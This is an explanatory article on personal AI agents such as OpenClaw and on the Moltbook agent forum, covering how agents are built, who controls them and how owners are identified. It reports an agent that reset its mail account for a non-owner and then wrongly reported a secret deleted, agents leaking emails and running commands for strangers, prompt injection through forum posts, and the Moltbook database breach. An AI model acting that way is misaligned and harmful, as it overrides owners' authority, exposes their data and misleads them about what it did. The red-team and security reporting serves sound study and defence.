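# Can AI agents with internet access act on their own behalf, and how far does identifying their owners limit them?

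## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on its own behalf?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps towards a goal. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, but with a browser, a command line or a mailbox, the same model can book a table, delete a folder or write to a stranger. Some agents run day and night and act when nobody is talking to them, and people describe them as acting "for themselves".

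Acting "on its own behalf" can describe several situations. One agent answers email at 4 a.m. because a timer started it. Another might pursue a goal that nobody gave it, or pay its own server bill. Knowing what an agent consists of helps to tell these situations apart, because whoever supplies a part can usually take it away.

### The parts of an agent

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay, and it took its current name in January 2026. Its central process, the gateway, runs continuously on a computer and links a model the owner chooses to chat apps, files and tools.

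When a message arrives, the gateway combines instructions, saved notes, recent conversation and a description of the available tools into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The gateway runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns an answer. The gateway, not the model, opens the mailbox, using a password or token that the owner has stored in the gateway.

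The model also keeps nothing from one session to the next except what the gateway or the agent has saved to a file. The template in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* includes this note to the agent: "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity".

| Part | What it does | Who supplies it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text that steers each step | The provider, usually for a fee | The provider, by closing the owner's account; the owner, by switching models |
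| Software | Runs the loop, keeps the schedule, carries out tool requests | Its developers; the owner installs it | The owner, by stopping it |
| Memory | Carries notes from one session to the next | The owner and the agent both write it | The owner, by editing or deleting files |
| Tools | Browse, run commands, send email, pay | Software developers and outside services | The owner, by disabling them; a service, by blocking them |
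| Credentials | Let the agent act through an account | A service issues them; the owner hands them over | The service or the owner, by revoking them |
| Machine | Keeps the rest running | The owner, or a hosting company that the owner pays | The owner, by switching it off; the hosting company, by ending the service |

A beginner needs only a few things to set up a personal AI agent. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* requires an Anthropic API key (a string of characters that lets the software call the company's models), WhatsApp on a phone, and a machine that stays on.

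Open-weights models are an important exception to the model row. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), researchers tried to break agents that had email and command lines, some running on Claude Opus and others on Kimi K2.5. Claude is proprietary, so Anthropic can refuse service. Kimi's developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that no provider can withdraw.

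The machine an agent runs on also affects what it can do. On a personal computer, OpenClaw has access by default to all the local files, credentials and services. Shapira and colleagues therefore put each agent on a rented virtual machine, where its owner can grant access to services one at a time. An agent's tools matter in the same way. One that can only post to Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, can do much less than one with a shell.

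### OpenClaw's files and its heartbeat

The owner shapes an OpenClaw agent mostly by writing plain text. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes a folder of standard files. AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md holds the persona, tone and boundaries, IDENTITY.md gives the agent's name, and USER.md gives the preferences of the person it works for. The agent's memory consists of daily logs and a file of long-term notes. If the owner rewrites a paragraph of SOUL.md, the agent behaves differently the next time the gateway loads the file.

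The agent can also rewrite the files. In the setup that Shapira and colleagues used, these included the agent's own operating instructions, so its instructions could come to differ from the ones its owner wrote.

These files guide the agent but cannot block its actions. A note about tools in AGENTS.md, for example, does not control which tools are available. The workspace is only the default folder, and commands can reach elsewhere on the computer unless the owner turns on a sandbox, a closed-off area for running programs. OpenClaw keeps credentials outside the workspace, which is sensible for backups, but without a sandbox this alone does not prevent the agent from reaching them.

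OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes how an owner can give an agent permanent authority over a defined programme of work, so that it acts without being prompted. Each order sets out what the agent may do, what triggers the work, which steps need a person's approval, and when the agent must stop and ask. In the sample order, an agent compiles a status report every Friday at 4 p.m. and delivers it without approval, but must not send it to outsiders and must flag unusual figures. The developers advise owners to begin with narrow authority and warn against telling an agent to do whatever it thinks best.

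OpenClaw has a scheduler that can start the work on Friday. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, it runs in the gateway process, outside the model. A scheduled task (a "cron job" in older versions, and an "automation" in OpenClaw's *Automations*) runs a set instruction at a set time, such as a morning briefing at seven. OpenClaw also has a heartbeat, which wakes the agent at a fixed interval to check whether there is anything to do. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation.

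Suppose an owner has left one line in a file named HEARTBEAT.md, asking the agent to quickly check the inbox for anything urgent. When the timer runs out at 2 p.m., the gateway first checks whether to skip the run. It does so if the hour falls outside a window the owner has set, if the agent is busy with other work, or if the file is empty. The gateway makes these checks without using the model, so a skipped run costs nothing in model fees.

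This time the checklist has a line in it, so the gateway sends a standard prompt where the owner's message would normally go. The prompt is an instruction to read the checklist, follow it strictly, and not "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". The model returns a request to open the mailbox. The gateway opens the mailbox with the owner's token and passes the new messages back to the model as text.

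If nothing looks urgent, the model returns HEARTBEAT_OK, the gateway discards the reply, and the owner isn't told about the run. If the landlord has written about a burst pipe, the model can return an alert, which reaches the owner's phone only if the owner has chosen a channel for it. The model can also return another tool request, such as one to reply to the landlord. The timer runs out again at 2.30.

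Oddly, this design stops the run when the checklist is empty but still sends the prompt when the checklist is missing, leaving the model to determine what happens next.

The newest version of OpenClaw makes the heartbeat part of the general scheduler. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first setup creates an ordinary job named "Proactive check", which still runs every 30 minutes by default and which the owner can edit, disable or delete. Much as before, a timer triggers a prompt and the agent either stays silent or acts, so "heartbeat" is still a useful name for this.

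### Owner, provider and non-owner

Shapira and colleagues define three roles by their authority over an agent. The **owner** is the human operator who first configures the agent, has administrative control over the environment it runs in, and can change or revoke its permissions. The **provider** is the organisation that supplies the underlying model. A **non-owner** is anyone who deals with the agent without administrative authority over it.

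A husband who messages his wife's agent every day is still a non-owner if only she can change its settings. An organisation can also be an owner, and a laboratory that tests its own agent on its own model is both owner and provider.

The provider shapes what the agent does through training and system-level limits, and the owner does so through instruction files and permissions. Shapira and colleagues call the combined result the agent's "values", by which they mean only the tendencies and constraints that show up in its operation.

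An email company is hard to place in this scheme because it has no authority over the agent and cannot edit its instructions, but it can close the account the agent sends mail from. Hosting companies and payment services are in a similar position.

### Initiative, ends and means

With the parts and the roles in hand, "acting on its own behalf" separates into three claims.

An agent acts on its **own initiative** when nobody has told it to act at that moment. The alert about the burst pipe is an example, because the owner had asked for inbox checks weeks earlier but nobody asked for anything at two o'clock. The degree of initiative depends on the setup. A scheduled task fixes both the time and the job, a heartbeat with a checklist lets the model judge what is urgent, and a heartbeat without one lets the model decide nearly everything.

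An agent that has this mechanism may not use it much. Shapira and colleagues found that people started most of the agents' actions, and that the agents rarely used heartbeats to pursue a goal over time, even after being told to act autonomously. Faulty timers may explain part of this, but the pattern persisted after the researchers fixed their setup. The finding concerns two models from early 2026 and may not apply to later ones.

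**Own ends** means acting for goals that nobody assigned. For example, an agent asked to help with a holiday might book the train and then start gathering followers for a travel blog that nobody wanted. This is harder to establish than initiative, because an action that surprises the owner can have more ordinary explanations. It may be a step towards the assigned goal, as when an agent opens an account to make a booking, or it may come from a loosely worded instruction. A non-owner may also have planted the goal in an email that the agent read, so the goal is that person's rather than the agent's own.

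An agent has **own means** when it acts with resources that no owner supplies. For example, an agent might sell birthday poems online and pay for its server and model with the income, so it would keep running if its owner's bank card expired. Earning money isn't enough if the income goes into an account in the owner's name, because the agent is then spending the owner's money, and the owner can empty the account.

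An agent can have any one of these without the others. The inbox agent has initiative, but its owner supplies its goal and electricity. This arrangement is common in human institutions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* likens OpenClaw to a trustee, who has a continuous duty and uses discretion, but for the good of a beneficiary.

An agent can have ends of its own without having means. One example would be an agent that runs only when its owner writes to it, on the owner's subscription, but favours one brand in all its shopping advice, though neither the owner nor anyone else gave it that aim. The poem seller would have means without ends of its own if it did nothing but write poems when customers ordered them, at a price its owner fixed.

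None of the three requires consciousness. An investigator can test for initiative by looking at what triggered a run, for ends by comparing the agent's conduct with every instruction it received, and for means by checking who pays and who controls the accounts. Shapira and colleagues likewise use words such as "believed" and "refused" to describe observable behaviour and the agent's own reports, and they make no claim about inner experience or legal personhood.

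An AI agent does not need legal personhood, even to have means of its own. A program that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it, whether or not any court would recognise the program as the owner.

An agent can also take initiative without having good judgement. Shapira and colleagues use a scale by the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky that runs from L0, no autonomy, to L5, full autonomy. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. An L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. Shapira and colleagues judge that OpenClaw agents have an L2 level of understanding but take actions suited to L4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration.

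### Identity and permission

When an agent acts on the world, someone else has to decide whether to go along with it. Suppose an agent writes to a hotel to cancel a booking. The hotel may want to know whether this is the same agent that made the booking last week, who owns it, so that a person can be held to account, and whether the owner allowed the cancellation. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, the hotel can be fairly sure who the owner is, because the guest's name is on the booking, and still not know whether she wants to cancel.

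Conversely, a service can determine exactly what an agent may do without necessarily identifying the agent. For example, an owner can give an agent a token that permits whoever holds it to read a calendar and do nothing more.

Owners do not always want their agents to be recognisable as AI. A sample standing order for social media in OpenClaw's documentation includes the rule "Never identify as AI in public-facing content". Readers of those posts would know the brand behind the account but not that an agent wrote them.

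Permission is the hardest of these to establish from outside, because it often exists only as a sentence in a private file. The hotel sees only a message from a working email account, and a mailbox password gives the agent access to the whole mailbox even if its written instructions permit less. In an example from UT Austin teaching slides, an agent receives the vague goal "fix grades and notify everyone" and credentials for the live system, which together give it broad authority. An unattended agent cannot check what its owner meant unless someone has built in a point where it must stop and ask. A read-only token is a more reliable limit than a written rule, because the service enforces it regardless of what the model produces.

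Agents face the same uncertainty about people. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing displayed identity with verified authority, because a familiar name on a chat message does not prove that the owner sent it. OpenClaw's system prompt names the owner, but the model cannot check whether the person typing is the owner. The owner's instructions and text from a stranger's email reach the model in the same stream, with nothing that reliably marks which the agent should obey.

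## What can an agent do if it can only post on one platform?

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents. It looks like Reddit, with posts, threaded comments, votes and thousands of topic boards called "submolts". Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Anyone can read the site, but only agents, most of which run on OpenClaw, are meant to post or comment.

An agent whose only tool is a Moltbook account has close to the least internet access that still lets it reach strangers. It can post, comment, vote, follow other accounts and send private messages, but it can't book a train or pay a bill because Moltbook's interface doesn't support those actions. It can affect things outside Moltbook only if a person or another agent reads a post and acts on it.

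An agent that can only post can still have effects elsewhere through its readers. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency that rose by 1,800% in a frenzy over supposedly sentient machines. People bought the coins, so no agent needed access to a bank account.

### How an agent gets an account

Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an investigation by a Brazilian magazine, describes registration as it worked at the start of October:

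1. The owner tells the agent to read a file of instructions from Moltbook.
2. The agent registers, and Moltbook returns an access key and a claim link.
3. The owner opens the link and confirms an email address.
4. The owner publishes a post on X with a verification code, which ties the agent to that X account.
5. The agent can then post, comment and vote by sending requests to Moltbook with its key attached.

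The claim proves that somebody could read one mailbox and post from one X account. It doesn't establish a legal name, because people can open an X account under any name. Li found that 18.3% of the agents that posted most regularly belonged to X accounts with no followers, compared with 28.5% of the least regular. Having no followers is a rough sign of a throwaway account, but some of those owners may never use X.

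The claim also doesn't show who writes the posts. Moltbook accepts a request from anyone with a valid key, whether a model produced the text or a person typed it. Within a week of the launch, Reece Rogers, a reporter at Wired, posted as an agent by copying the web requests in the agents' instructions and sending them himself.

In February Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a test to keep people out. When an agent submits a post, the site can return a short arithmetic problem written in words and garbled with stray symbols. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* that their own agents had to send the answer, to two decimal places, within five minutes. The post stayed invisible until the agent answered, and an account would be suspended after ten failures.

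A language model solves such a puzzle in seconds, but a person can also paste it into a chatbot or solve it by hand. The security firm 10a Labs (2026) notes in *When Agents Talk* that people can post through agent accounts either way. Solving the puzzle therefore shows at most that a model was available at the time of posting.

Most Moltbook accounts have no confirmed owner. On 6 June 2026, Moltbook's counter showed 206,839 verified agents out of 2,895,874 registered, or 7.1%. By 1 October, Exame found 214,000 out of 2.92 million, or 7.3%. Many of the rest probably do nothing. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) traced more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments to only about 185,000 active agents.

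Moltbook also has a policy of one agent per person. According to Wilson and colleagues, the policy relies on ownership of an X account, so it can be enforced only as far as X prevents people from opening more than one.

### The rules under Meta

Days after the purchase, Moltbook replaced its five short rules with a long legal document. Under its main clause, printed in capitals, AI agents gain no "legal eligibility" from using the service, and users are "solely responsible" for anything their agents do or fail to do, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook*. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, adds that this applies "whether they act autonomously or otherwise". So an owner can't answer a complaint by saying that the agent wrote the post on its own.

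Digital Today reports that the earlier terms made the agents themselves responsible for their posts. Since nobody can sue an agent or collect damages from it, in practice nobody was answerable for a post. The new terms fix this, at least formally. Owners must be at least 13 or have a parent's consent, and they still sign up through X rather than with a Meta login.

Meta also seems to have tightened access. The blog mjtsai (2026) quotes a summary by an X user, Prakash, saying that Moltbook had cancelled every existing key and that owners had to accept the new terms and pass human verification to get another. If that is right, most unverified accounts are still listed but can't post. That would also explain how the site can list 2.7 million unverified agents while the Meta executive Vishal Shah, in The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*,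 describes a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners".

The agent is still linked to its owner through an email address and an X account. A clause that makes the owner responsible helps a victim only if someone can identify the person behind that X account.

### When anyone could post as any agent

In its first days Moltbook lost even this link. Schlicht has said that an AI assistant built the site and that he wrote none of the code. On 31 January researchers at the security company Wiz found a key to the site's database in the code it sends to every visitor's browser. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains why this was a problem.

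Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database service. Some Supabase keys are meant to be public, because separate rules limit which rows of data a key's holder can read or change. Moltbook had not turned those rules on, so anyone with the public key could read or change all the data. When the researchers requested a few rows from the table of agents, the database returned the agents' access keys.

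About 1.5 million such keys were publicly accessible. A stranger could have taken a well-known agent's key and posted under its name, and Moltbook would have handled the request as if the agent had sent it. The same table held the tokens people use to claim agents, so a stranger could presumably have claimed an agent that had no owner yet.

Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC, and Moltbook secured the most sensitive tables at 23:29. Outsiders could still change existing posts, which the researchers proved by replacing the title and text of a live post with a test message. Moltbook blocked such edits at 00:44 on 1 February and secured the last tables at 01:00.

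Normally a reader can trace a post to an agent's account, and from there to the X user who claimed it. But once strangers could obtain the keys, a post under an agent's name might have come from the agent, its owner or anyone who had found the database. Outsiders could also edit posts, so even a message the agent had written might have been changed since. Moltbook later reset all the keys, which protected new posts but could not show who had written the old ones.

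According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people exploited the site's security holes to stage one of its most famous posts, in which an agent appeared to urge others to develop a secret language that humans could not read. The post is therefore not a reliable example of an agent acting on its own.

### How much of it was the agents' own?

Early on, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, and Elon Musk saw it as the start of the singularity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Welcome to Moltbook* collects many such comments, including one by the economist Alex Tabarrok. Tabarrok argued that it often doesn't matter whether AIs really have wants and goals, since they act as if they did. He thought human intelligence grew because people formed networks, and that machine intelligence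 was now growing the same way, but much faster.

Tabarrok is right that an agent doesn't need an inner life to have effects, but his argument assumes that the agents themselves were acting, which the sceptics disputed. Mowshowitz's list of the top posts that weekend consists largely of cryptocurrency promotions, along with a test post that had no comments. The programmer Simon Willison thought the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* recounts that CNBC went further and reported that people appeared to be directing each post. Karpathy soon changed his mind and called the site "a dumpster fire".

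In the exposed database, Wiz counted about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. The average is a poor guide to the typical owner, because the site didn't limit registrations and one person could create thousands of accounts with a short script. But it does make the 1.5 million figure nearly worthless as a measure of how many agents were using the site. 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days, and only about 39,500 accounts wrote them.

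Agents could still act on their own initiative even if a few people owned many of them. One person can set up 88 agents and leave them running unattended on timers. Li looked at when accounts posted to find out how often this happened.

An agent that wakes on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, Li reasoned, while an owner who steps in and orders a post breaks the rhythm. For each account Li computed the coefficient of variation:

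coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

An agent that posts after three gaps of four hours scores 0. One with gaps of one, one and ten hours has the same mean gap but scores above 1. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation and a score above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

The data covered 22,020 agents, of which 7,807 had posted at least three times and could receive a score. Of these, 26.5% looked autonomous, 36.8% looked human-prompted and 36.7% fell in between. Li also traced six viral episodes to the accounts that began them, and none of those accounts looked clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one was mixed and two had posted too little to classify.

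I would not be comfortable calling these percentages a measurement of autonomy.

Li assumed that agents wake every four hours or more, but OpenClaw's default heartbeat is far more frequent, and Moltbook's documentation now recommends a visit every 30 minutes. An agent that wakes every half hour and posts only when it has something to add will leave uneven gaps between its posts even if no human intervenes. A person who schedules advertisements at exact intervals will look autonomous.

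Li compared the timing with other signs of human involvement, such as promotional content and throwaway X accounts. These signs agreed with the timing, but only weakly, and the timing categories accounted for about 3% of the variation in the content score.

The security breach provided another check, because it took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but the outage could also distort the score. If the long gap counted as an interval, an agent that posted every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, would score about 1.5 even though nobody had interfered with it.

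Li calls the viral stories "overwhelmingly human-driven" in the abstract, which is a strong phrase for three accounts out of six. It is safer to conclude that timers and people both produced much of the early activity, and that nobody has shown that an unprompted agent produced any of the famous episodes. CNBC's claim that people directed every post also looks too strong.

### What the owner's settings change

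An agent that posts unattended may still be following its owner closely. Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University tested this by running thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. A timer started each agent every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions per agent. One agent kept the default settings. Four had different personalities in SOUL.md, four ran on different models, and four had different rules and memory settings in AGENTS.md.

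| What differed | Agents | Average words per post or comment | Submolts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default settings) | 1 | 92 | 8 |
| Personality | 4 | 9 to 261 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 4 | 96 to 216 | 1 to 6 |
| Rules and memory | 4 | 66 to 93 | 4 to 11 |

Personality had the largest effect on length. "Oracle", which had instructions in its file to speak rarely, averaged nine words, and "Explainer" averaged 261. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than twice as much as GPT 5.4 under the same instructions. An agent called "Contrarian" used phrases of disagreement about three times as often per sentence as the default agent.

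The guardrails had a less predictable effect. Wilson and colleagues told two agents to check each action for accuracy and safety before taking it, and let two others use their own judgement. The researchers wiped one cautious agent's memory after every session, and it used eleven submolts, more than any other agent in the study. The other cautious agent kept its memory and used only four. The study tested each combination of settings on only one agent, so either result could be chance.

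The design also limits what the experiment can show about initiative, because all thirteen agents had the same checklist, which told them at every session to read the feed, find three interesting posts, comment and vote. They had some choice over what to write and where, but Wilson and colleagues had already decided that the agents would take part. The study is therefore good evidence that an owner's files shape what an agent posts, but it didn't test whether an agent would join a forum if nobody suggested it.

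10a Labs calls this arrangement "delegated agency" and adds that no one person's wishes fully explain the results, because agents respond to each other and the site's ranking affects what each of them reads. Many agents on Moltbook act on their own initiative within a routine that somebody set up, but there is little evidence that they have ends of their own.

The site has also become much duller. Exame compared posts from the viral phase with posts from June to September and found that the share mentioning Crustafarianism, the agents' lobster-themed religion, fell from 16.7% to 0.7%, while the share about agent engineering rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the recent sample, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the early one, which makes the site hard to describe as a society, whoever runs those accounts.

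### The limit applies to the account

Moltbook's interface restricts only what anyone can do with a Moltbook key. An OpenClaw agent that holds a key may also have access to a command line, its owner's files and a mailbox, and Moltbook cannot detect or block that access.

Agents read posts as well as write them, and a stranger's post reaches the model in the same stream as the owner's instructions. The post can include instructions of its own, a technique known as prompt injection. Suppose a post recommends a "skill", an add-on that gives an agent a new ability, and includes the command to install it. An agent that can only post on Moltbook can at worst repeat the advice. If the agent also has a command line, the model may have the gateway run the command on the owner's computer.

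10a Labs used a language model to sort the 228,684 posts and classed 18.28% as harmful. This figure overstates the harm, because most of those posts fell into a category for manipulative rhetoric, which 10a Labs admits may be too broad. The explicitly malicious posts, which a security specialist also reviewed, numbered 3,378, or 1.48% of all posts. They included attempts to steal credentials, commands to run on the host computer and advice to send traffic through a stranger's server.

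10a Labs found that 1.48% of posts were malicious, but an agent that visits all day would still see many of them. The agents in the Columbia experiment fetched the 25 newest posts at each visit. If malicious posts were spread evenly, an agent would see one about every three visits. 10a Labs counted posts rather than successful attacks, so its figures don't measure how many agents obeyed. The harm to the victim is the same whether a person or another agent wrote the instruction.

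An agent that can read its owner's secrets can also leak them by posting on a single forum. Wiz found 4,060 private conversations between agents in the exposed database, and some contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text.

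## What changes when an agent can use the rest of the web?

An agent that can only post on Moltbook affects the outside world through its readers, but one that also has a browser, a command line and a payment card can act there directly.

Suppose an owner asks an agent to replace her broken kettle. The agent could read reviews, put a kettle in her basket at a shop where she has an account, register at a cheaper shop, write a script that checks prices every hour, ask for advice on a cooking forum, and pay. Each step takes a different tool, and someone other than the agent can block it.

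### The tools and their gates

| Tool access | What it adds | Gate that remains | Who controls the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading pages | Finding and comparing information | Blocks on automated visitors, login pages | The website |
| Acting in the owner's logged-in accounts | Placing orders, sending messages, downloading private records | Terms of service, a repeated password check before risky steps | The website; the owner, by logging out |
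| Opening new accounts | A presence on services the owner never joined | Email or phone check, CAPTCHA | The website, and the company behind the mailbox or phone number |
| Running code | Installing programs, building missing tools | Sandbox, limits on the agent's user rights | The owner; a hosting company, by ending the service |
| Publishing | Websites, posts, mass email | Terms of service, moderation, spam filters | The hosting company, platform or mail company |
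| Paying | Buying goods, renting servers | Card limits, the bank's approval | The card issuer; the owner, by cancelling the card |

Reading has the smallest effect on anyone else, although a web page can contain planted instructions, just as a Moltbook post can.

An agent that controls its owner's browser can use the accounts she is logged in to without needing her passwords. When she logs in to a shop, the shop's site stores a token, or cookie, in her browser, and the browser sends it back with every later request. The agent's requests include the cookie too, so an order the agent places looks to the shop like an order from her. The owner can avoid this by giving the agent a separate browser in which she has never logged in to anything.

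To open a new account, an agent usually has to confirm an email address or phone number, and often has to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The email check doesn't stop an agent that can read a mailbox, because it can follow the confirmation link. It can also request password resets for the owner's other accounts and read the reset messages, so a mailbox is one of the riskiest things to give it. A phone check is harder to get past if the code goes to a phone the owner carries.

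A command line lets an agent make up for tools it lacks, for example by installing a mail program. But to get into someone else's account, the agent still needs a credential or has to break in.

Payment is usually the most tightly controlled step, because a bank issues a card to a person it has identified, can refuse a purchase, and may ask the cardholder to approve it on her phone. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay without a bank, but only where the seller accepts the currency.

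### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents most of these tools. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent operated around the clock on its own isolated machine and talked to its owner, and sometimes to other agents, on Discord. The researchers did not restrict the agents' tools, and some agents could run commands with administrator rights.

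The agents' first task was to greet the members of the lab by email. They received only names, so they had to find the addresses, and a person corrected them on Discord when they failed. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break the agents with flattery, false urgency, impersonation of the owners and other tactics.

Researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents ran commands for people who had no authority over them. One agent, Ash, gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Another, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number but handed over the whole email that contained it. The agents did refuse some requests completely. One would not forge a sender's address, and Jarvis would not alter stored emails directly, although it was technically able to.

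In another case, a non-owner told Ash a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash's mail program had no delete command. After the non-owner had twice approved resetting the whole account on Ash's machine, Ash did so and reported that the secret was gone, but it had only destroyed its own access to the mailbox. Ash's owner could still see the email on Proton's website, because Proton controlled the mail and Ash controlled only its mail program.

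Getting that mailbox had taken a lot of human help:

1. The researchers gave Ash a working browser, with advice from Cursor, an AI coding assistant that had connected to Ash's machine.
2. Ash tried to register for an email account by itself and failed.
3. Ash searched for email companies and settled on ProtonMail together with the researchers. It couldn't complete the registration, so a person stepped in.
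4. Ash still couldn't log in, because its browser tool didn't work properly with ProtonMail's pages.
5. The researchers and Cursor switched to mail programs that run from the command line and fixed the problems one by one. The next day, an email from Ash arrived.

Shapira and colleagues don't record which part of the registration stopped Ash, so its failure is not evidence that CAPTCHAs work. Some of the trouble came from incompatible software, which developers can fix. The researchers also mention an agent that set up an email service on its own over several hours. It compared email companies, found suitable programs and corrected its mistaken assumptions, but most of the agents' attempts to configure themselves needed a person's help.

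The timers allowed agents to continue such work without help. An agent opening an email account could write the remaining steps into HEARTBEAT.md, and each half-hourly run would take up the next one. The agents almost never did this, and asked their owners for detailed instructions instead. Shapira and colleagues found that getting the agents to behave autonomously was surprisingly close to ordinary programming, only in plain language. Many actions that looked autonomous happened because a person had restarted a failed job or typed "check email".

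The agents showed more initiative once someone had prompted them. Andy, who owned both Doug and Mira, sent a short reminder to check email and handle all replies. Both agents then posted summaries of their recent work on Discord, and Doug noticed that the same researcher had asked each of them to move files. Doug had refused, but Mira had complied. He warned her that the request looked like an attempt at manipulation, and over several exchanges they agreed to be more careful, without further prompting. Mira also asked Andy for guidance.

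Some agents, when given a short-lived job, also started a background process with no stopping condition, reported success and moved on. The process kept running without any new instruction, but this was carelessness rather than initiative, since no model was deciding to continue.

These findings come from six agents, two models and an early version of OpenClaw. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, which a single example can show, and did not try to estimate how often anything happens. They also do not report how many actions were prompted and how many were unprompted. Twenty people messaged the agents constantly for two weeks, so the study may be a poor guide to what an agent does when left alone.

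### How much agents finish

The research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) to measure how often an agent completes a job, which *Agents of Chaos* doesn't show. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts and tracing the order through email and bank pages. Partway through, a new email changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user, played by a language model.

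The benchmark has two scores. Full completion counts only tasks in which the agent gets everything right. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint, and a task has about 27 checkpoints on average. If a task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that passed 26 would get a partial score of 96% and no credit for full completion.

In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% of tasks fully completed but used less than a fifth as much text. On OSWorld-Verified, an older test with much shorter tasks, Opus 4.8 scores 83.5%.

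Full completion is the useful measure for an owner who needs her expenses paid, but the partial score is more informative about risk, because an agent that fails a task may already have sent emails and changed records.

The agents could click, type and write code well enough. They failed because they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

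This seems to contradict *Agents of Chaos*, in which agents asked for instructions too readily. The models differ, which may explain some of the contradiction, but so do the agents' instructions. An OSWorld agent begins with a definite job and needs to ask about one missing detail, while Ash was loosely instructed to be autonomous and had to work out what to do next. An agent can ask for instructions when it should plan its own work and still guess at a missing detail that it should ask about.

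Later OSWorld scores could be higher because of different tasks or wider tool access, as well as better models. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses only the 82 tasks from the August version of the benchmark that work offline. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 tasks from the June version, but its agent has a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, while most of the main official baselines use only the screen. Models released since June may also do better than Opus 4.8 did.

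None of these scores measures whether an agent can get past the barriers that real websites put up. XLANG Lab hosts its own copies of 31 websites, partly because live sites block automated visitors.

### Open-ended goals on the real internet

Agents in the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, use the real internet. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. According to the AI Village blog, they can send email, build websites and post on social media, as a person with a computer can.

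AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* gives separate results for periods with and without human help. When people could join the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in San Francisco's Dolores Park. When the chat was closed to people, the agents made $200 selling their own merchandise, recruited 39 participants for an experiment they had designed, and gained 98 Substack subscribers.

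AI Digest calls the later achievements almost fully autonomous, but adds that the audience and customers were often people who followed the project. An unknown agent would probably have sold fewer T-shirts.

The agents improved during the year. Early on, OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets and referred to a phone and a budget it didn't have. Late-2025 agents did much better but still had trouble logging in and getting software online. In November the agents spent eleven days on a daily puzzle game. According to a model-written summary from AI Digest, which may contain mistakes, they spent most of that time on deployment bugs and authentication problems and also sent more than 120 marketing emails.

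AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* describes how the project repeated its charity fundraiser in 2026 with newer models, a similar number of hours and full autonomy. The agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, all more impressive than the previous year's work, but raised less money.

The organisers think this is partly because an AI-run fundraiser is no longer a novelty. The agents also had less human help than in 2025. Since the models, the help and the public's interest all changed at once, the comparison can't show that better agents are worse fundraisers. It does show that skill at making websites doesn't guarantee donations, because people can ignore the websites.

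### Amazon, Perplexity and whose permission counts

A website can also block an agent that can do the task and has its owner's approval. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is about such a case.

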